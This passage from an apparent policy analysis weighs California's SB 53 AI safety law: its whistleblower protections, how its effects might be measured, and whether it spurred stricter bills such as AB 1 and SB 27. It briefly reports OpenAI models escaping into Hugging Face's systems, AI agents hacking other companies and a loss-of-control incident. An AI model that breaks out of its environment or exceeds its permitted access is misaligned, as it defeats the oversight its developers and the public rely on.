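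Outsiders can't tell from these accounts why OpenAI dismissed her. Even if her objections were the reason, SB 53 probably wouldn't help her, because sexual content is not a catastrophic risk under the Act. The state's general whistleblower law would apply only if she had reported something she reasonably believed was illegal. The case also shows that retaliation is hard to count, because an employer that dismisses a critic usually gives another reason, which may be the real one.

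### How far the older findings carry over

Accounting fraud breaks a clear rule and leaves records, so an investigator who gets a tip can check it by comparing the company's books with its bank statements. Some whistleblower reports about AI are similar. If an employee says the company skipped a test that its safety framework promised, or altered the results before publishing them, there should be documents to prove it. The older studies are most relevant to these reports.

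Studies of fraud reporting are less relevant to warnings about danger. Suppose a tester thinks a model has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and the company puts the chance at 0.5 percent. Both may be honest. Three years without a catastrophe would do little to settle who is right, because there was an 86 percent chance of that even if the tester was right. Researchers can sort true fraud reports from false ones, at least roughly, but they couldn't sort these warnings the same way. They therefore couldn't easily tell whether a law had brought out more real dangers or just more warnings from pessimists.

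Officials would have the same difficulty. The extra complaints in Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's study led to more penalties because a safety inspector could visit the workplace and recognize a violation. More warnings about AI models won't lead to better detection unless the officials who receive them have access to the models and enough expertise to test them.

The field is also very small. If six people saw the results of an evaluation, an anonymous report about it leaves six suspects, and the company may be able to narrow them down without special software. A nurse who exposes billing fraud can often find work at another hospital, but there are only a few frontier developers, and a safety researcher known for going to the authorities may worry about getting hired by any of them. Dey and colleagues found that 42 percent of the whistleblowers whose careers they could follow were working in a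 different industry about eight years later. For an AI safety researcher, changing industries could mean giving up safety work.

Other differences make AI staff more likely to speak up than the average employee. Many took their jobs because they worry about catastrophe. Experienced researchers are in demand, and some have more savings than an ordinary whistleblower. The signers of the "Right to Warn" letter spoke out before any AI whistleblower law existed. If people like them would speak up without protection, it adds less than it would in another industry. Protection might have more effect on their cautious colleagues, who rarely appear in surveys or newspapers.

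### What California's first figures can show

California is due to publish its first official summary of employees' reports in January 2027 or later. Until then, the public won't know how many people have used SB 53's protections, what they reported, whether officials confirmed any of it or whether anyone suffered for reporting. The summary may not answer all these questions, because reports made inside a company won't necessarily reach the state.

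A count of zero would be especially hard to interpret. It could mean that developers did nothing worth reporting, that they fixed problems after internal reports, that staff were afraid, or that the people who saw the dangers were contractors, whom SB 53 doesn't cover. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask staff whether they had seen a serious danger or violation in the past year, and then whether they had reported it and to whom, because the count leaves out people who saw something and didn't report it.

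SB 53 protects employees but not contractors, who often do similar safety testing, so researchers could compare the two groups to estimate whether the law leads more people to report dangers. They could ask people in both groups who saw a serious problem whether they reported it, and check whether the share who did rose more among employees than among contractors between 2025 and 2027. They would have to combine data from several companies to get enough cases, and would underestimate the law's effect if contractors got protected colleagues to report for them. They should start soon, because people's memories of what they did in 2025 are already fading.

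Better detection would be visible in the outcomes of whistleblowers' reports. The attorney general could publish how many reports he investigated, how many he confirmed and how many contained information missing from developers' own reports, combining cases where necessary to hide people's identities. Companies could publish the same figures for their internal channels, along with how many of the people who reported a concern were still employed a year later.

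Deterrence will take longest to measure, because measuring it requires a record of violations that doesn't depend on whistleblowers. Illinois's audits could provide one from 2028, since they will happen whether or not anyone complains. If auditors keep finding breaches that staff knew about and didn't report, the protections aren't working. If they find few breaches, researchers would still have to work out whether developers were behaving better or had promised less.

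## Whether modest laws lead to stronger ones or take their place

SB 53's biggest effect may be on later laws. Critics who put innovation first predict that a law that costs little to comply with will lead to more expensive ones. If they are right, states with disclosure laws should adopt tougher rules sooner than similar states without disclosure laws.

Critics who put safety first predict that passing a weak law leaves too little political will to pass a strong one. If they are right, we would expect legislators to pass weak laws in place of tougher bills and then move on to other subjects.

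### New York went down and Illinois went up

New York best fits the prediction that modest laws take the place of stronger ones. California enacted its law, SB 53, first (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*), and Governor Hochul then negotiated the release ban out of New York's bill. But Governor Newsom had vetoed a similar ban in 2024, when he had no weaker law to point to, so Hochul might have rejected New York's even without SB 53. In that case, SB 53 gave her a model for a bill she could sign instead of vetoing.

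Illinois fits the prediction that modest laws lead to stronger ones. It took most of the text of California's law and added annual audits. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places the bill's passage before June 4, 2026, so legislators can't have been reacting to the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems in July, though they could have been reacting to Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April. The idea of requiring audits wasn't new, since SB 1047 and an early draft of SB 53 both included them.

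A first law can also be weakened later. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination with a milder one based on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the original law. But that law was demanding, so its replacement is weak evidence about what happens after a modest one.

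### Attempts to override the states

Congress could stop any sequence of state laws through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Republicans had tried this before SB 53 existed, with a proposed moratorium on state AI laws in the summer of 2025. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new preemption language about seven weeks after Newsom signed SB 53.

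President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement saying that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law. New York and Illinois passed their laws despite the order, and SB 53 was still in force at the end of November.

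Only Congress can settle the matter, and its newer proposal would put more in place of state laws than its earlier one. The Institute for Law & AI says the 2025 moratorium would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing". The draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI development for three years but replace them with federal duties such as incident reporting. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could preempt all three state frontier laws. The institute thinks Congress shouldn't pass the draft as written, but it says a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

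Having state laws to trade away may have helped Democrats get those federal duties. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that preemption needs support from both parties even when the president wants it. Democrats have little reason to give up three working state laws without getting something in return.

The narrower FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July, would go beyond SB 53 in at least one way. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it would let a federal official restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

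The same bill would put a ceiling on state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed a floor instead, under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. If the federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, California could require a report within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling. A floor can be hard to apply, though, because someone has to decide whether a state law that requires fuller reports but sets a later deadline is more protective.

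None of this is law. Eleven AI bills got through House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that haven't passed will expire when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). That makes a federal minimum standard more likely than it was in July.

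### The White House Accord and the ban bill

The Trump administration also negotiated voluntary commitments directly with AI companies, and on September 29, 2026, the companies and the president signed them as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

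The Accord calls for the outside check that California's legislators removed, a year before Illinois's audits begin, but it doesn't build on SB 53 or replace it. The commitments have no legal penalty of their own, though SB 53 could supply one. If OpenAI wrote the promise to hire an auditor into its safety framework, California could sue it for not hiring one. However, companies could cite the Accord as a reason not to pass laws. Newsom's office contrasts its own plans with "the voluntary approach that has predominated in Washington".

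Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a far stricter bill, which would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill departs from SB 53's approach, since a developer couldn't comply by publishing a plan. Reason reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

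The ban bill is some evidence against the claim that modest laws use up the political will for stronger ones. The evidence is weak, because two members of Congress can introduce a bill that has no chance of passing.

### California comes back for more

In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a way to certify independent organizations that can assess AI models for risk. Safety groups supported it and technology trade associations opposed it, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Later that month he ordered a state agency to study four changes to the state's AI laws:

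- placing independent evaluators inside large developers' labs;
- having outsiders verify safety frameworks and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover losses of control like those of the summer.

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes SB 53 as having established "baseline requirements". CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The agency's report went further than the order. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards itself, be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and have the power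 to cap recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)).

Legislators introduced the resulting bills on December 7. AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would amend SB 53 and rename it the ASSURE Act. Developers would have to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, and warn an authority within one hour if lives were in imminent danger. State-assigned evaluators would work inside large developers. The Office of Emergency Services, which now mostly receives reports, could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

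AB 1 would also cover more companies. It would count developers as large if they spend over $100 million a year on frontier research, so a well-funded company with no revenue could no longer avoid the full duties. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz 2026), a commentary on the bills, AB 1 would also lower the training threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations.

SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would regulate how fast companies develop AI. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), developers would have to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their computing between reducing risk, research, and serving customers. The emergency office could limit the computing they devote to frontier research, set a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay their use of new models to automate AI research. If a developer spent 60 percent of its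 computing on research and the office capped that share at 40 percent, the developer would have to move a third of its research computing to other uses. The effect on innovation would not be negligible, and the bill is meant to slow development when safety falls behind. A third bill would put a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026)).

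| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it does with SB 53's approach |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Copies it, in place of a tougher bill |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Builds on it |
| Executive order of December 2025 | In effect | Attacks state AI laws without replacing them |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Would replace state laws with federal duties for three years |
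| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | Would build on it nationally; the wording decides whether states could go further |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with deadlines in December and January | Ignores it, but adds audits |
| Superintelligence ban | Bill in Congress | Ignores it |
| AB 1 | Introduced | Builds on it by amending SB 53 |
| SB 27 | Introduced | Adds limits on development that SB 53 never had |

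### How SB 53 may have helped the stricter bills

AB 1 is the best evidence for the innovation critics. Fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, a disclosure law, legislators proposed amending it to add resident evaluators and shutdown orders. Two of the groups behind AB 1, Encode and the Secure AI Project, had also backed SB 53, so winning a modest law doesn't seem to have weakened their drive for a stronger one.

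SB 53's public failure probably also helped, because it gave legislators a specific gap to fix: state officials said the Hugging Face intrusion didn't have to be reported. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) cites this gap in its case for AB 1, and says that much of what the public knows about the incidents came from companies' voluntary reports. The Reason Foundation had warned that legislators might respond to disappointing transparency rules with stricter ones.

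SB 53's supporters hoped it would produce evidence for later lawmakers, but as far as the public can tell, most of the evidence behind the stricter bills has come from other sources. If AB 1 passes, SB 53 will have contributed a legal text, an office and an embarrassing gap, but perhaps little knowledge.

### Other explanations

The incidents of 2026 could explain most of this without SB 53. Newsom's order mentions AI agents hacking other companies, and people apparently trying to use AI to make biological weapons. Washington had no federal disclosure law to build on, but it still produced an accord with outside audits and a bill to ban superintelligence in the same month as Newsom's order. The comparison with California isn't clean, since members of Congress had watched the states, but it suggests that stricter proposals didn't need a modest law to come first.

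Faster AI progress is probably the main reason for SB 27. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project wrote that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. Mowshowitz supports the bill because he now thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. He says he wouldn't have endorsed it a year earlier because he would have worried about clumsy enforcement. SB 53's rules on internal use are at most a distant precursor to a cap on research computing.

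The companies' positions have changed too. In August, OpenAI asked California for a wider law. In December, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote that governments would need to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly welcomed the California bills, though they don't speak for their employers. One OpenAI employee had doubts about SB 27's limits on computing. Complying with SB 53 may have made companies more comfortable with regulation, but OpenAI may have made its request because its own models had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier.

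Illinois is the hardest case for these explanations, because its legislators added audits before the summer's incidents. But Mythos and the audit provisions of earlier bills are enough to explain why they did.

### Why the two sides read the same events differently

SB 53's political value to a person is the change it causes in the probability of a strict law, multiplied by what that law is worth to them. Critics who put innovation first think SB 53 makes a strict law more likely and that such a law would do more harm than good. Critics who put safety first favor a strict law but think SB 53 makes one less likely, so both groups conclude that its political effect is bad.

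If AB 1 passes and SB 53 helped it pass, Δ*p* was positive. A safety advocate should then count SB 53 as a success, while an opponent of regulation will see the outcome they feared, even if the two agree on all the facts. A developer that expects a strict law to cost it $10 billion, and thinks SB 53 made that law five percentage points more likely, should add $500 million to SB 53's cost. That is a hundred times a $5 million compliance budget, and it would explain why a company might fight a law whose paperwork it could easily afford.

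Some safety advocates could still object that the strict law came too late. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 percent under no law, 0.95 percent under a weak one and 0.5 percent under a strong one. Two years of the weak law followed by one year of the strong law give a total chance of about 2.4 percent. If legislators would otherwise have had no law for one year and then passed the strong one, the total would have been about 2 percent, so the weak law did harm. If they would otherwise have passed nothing for three years, the total would have been about 3 percent, so the weak law did good.

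### What a fair test would need

Researchers would have to estimate what would have happened without SB 53, and three states with disclosure laws are too few for much confidence. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois may have passed these laws because they were already keen to regulate AI. It would be better to compare these states with ones where a disclosure bill narrowly failed, since their politics are more alike. Legislators in both groups heard about the same incidents in 2026, so a difference in how they responded would be better evidence than California's stricter bills alone.

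Suppose that by the end of 2028, two of the three states with disclosure laws have imposed binding limits on developers, and so have two of ten similar states without such laws. If just one of the two disclosure states had decided differently, the rate for that group would fall from 67 percent to 33, so its lead over the other group's 20 percent would be weaker support for the innovation critics than it looks. The researchers should also count laws rather than bills, and decide beforehand what makes a law stricter, or they could count every amendment as an escalation.

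Displacement is even harder to detect, because a bill that an advocacy group never drafted doesn't appear in any legislative record. Researchers could ask the groups what they had planned before SB 53 passed, and ask Hochul's staff whether she would have vetoed New York's original bill.

The next California session will partly test both predictions. If AB 1 and SB 27 fail despite the incidents, a sympathetic attorney general and a governor who has promised to act, it will be hard to argue that a disclosure law leads quickly to heavy regulation. If they pass, the claim that SB 53 used up the political will for stronger laws will be hard to defend for California, though it may still hold for New York.
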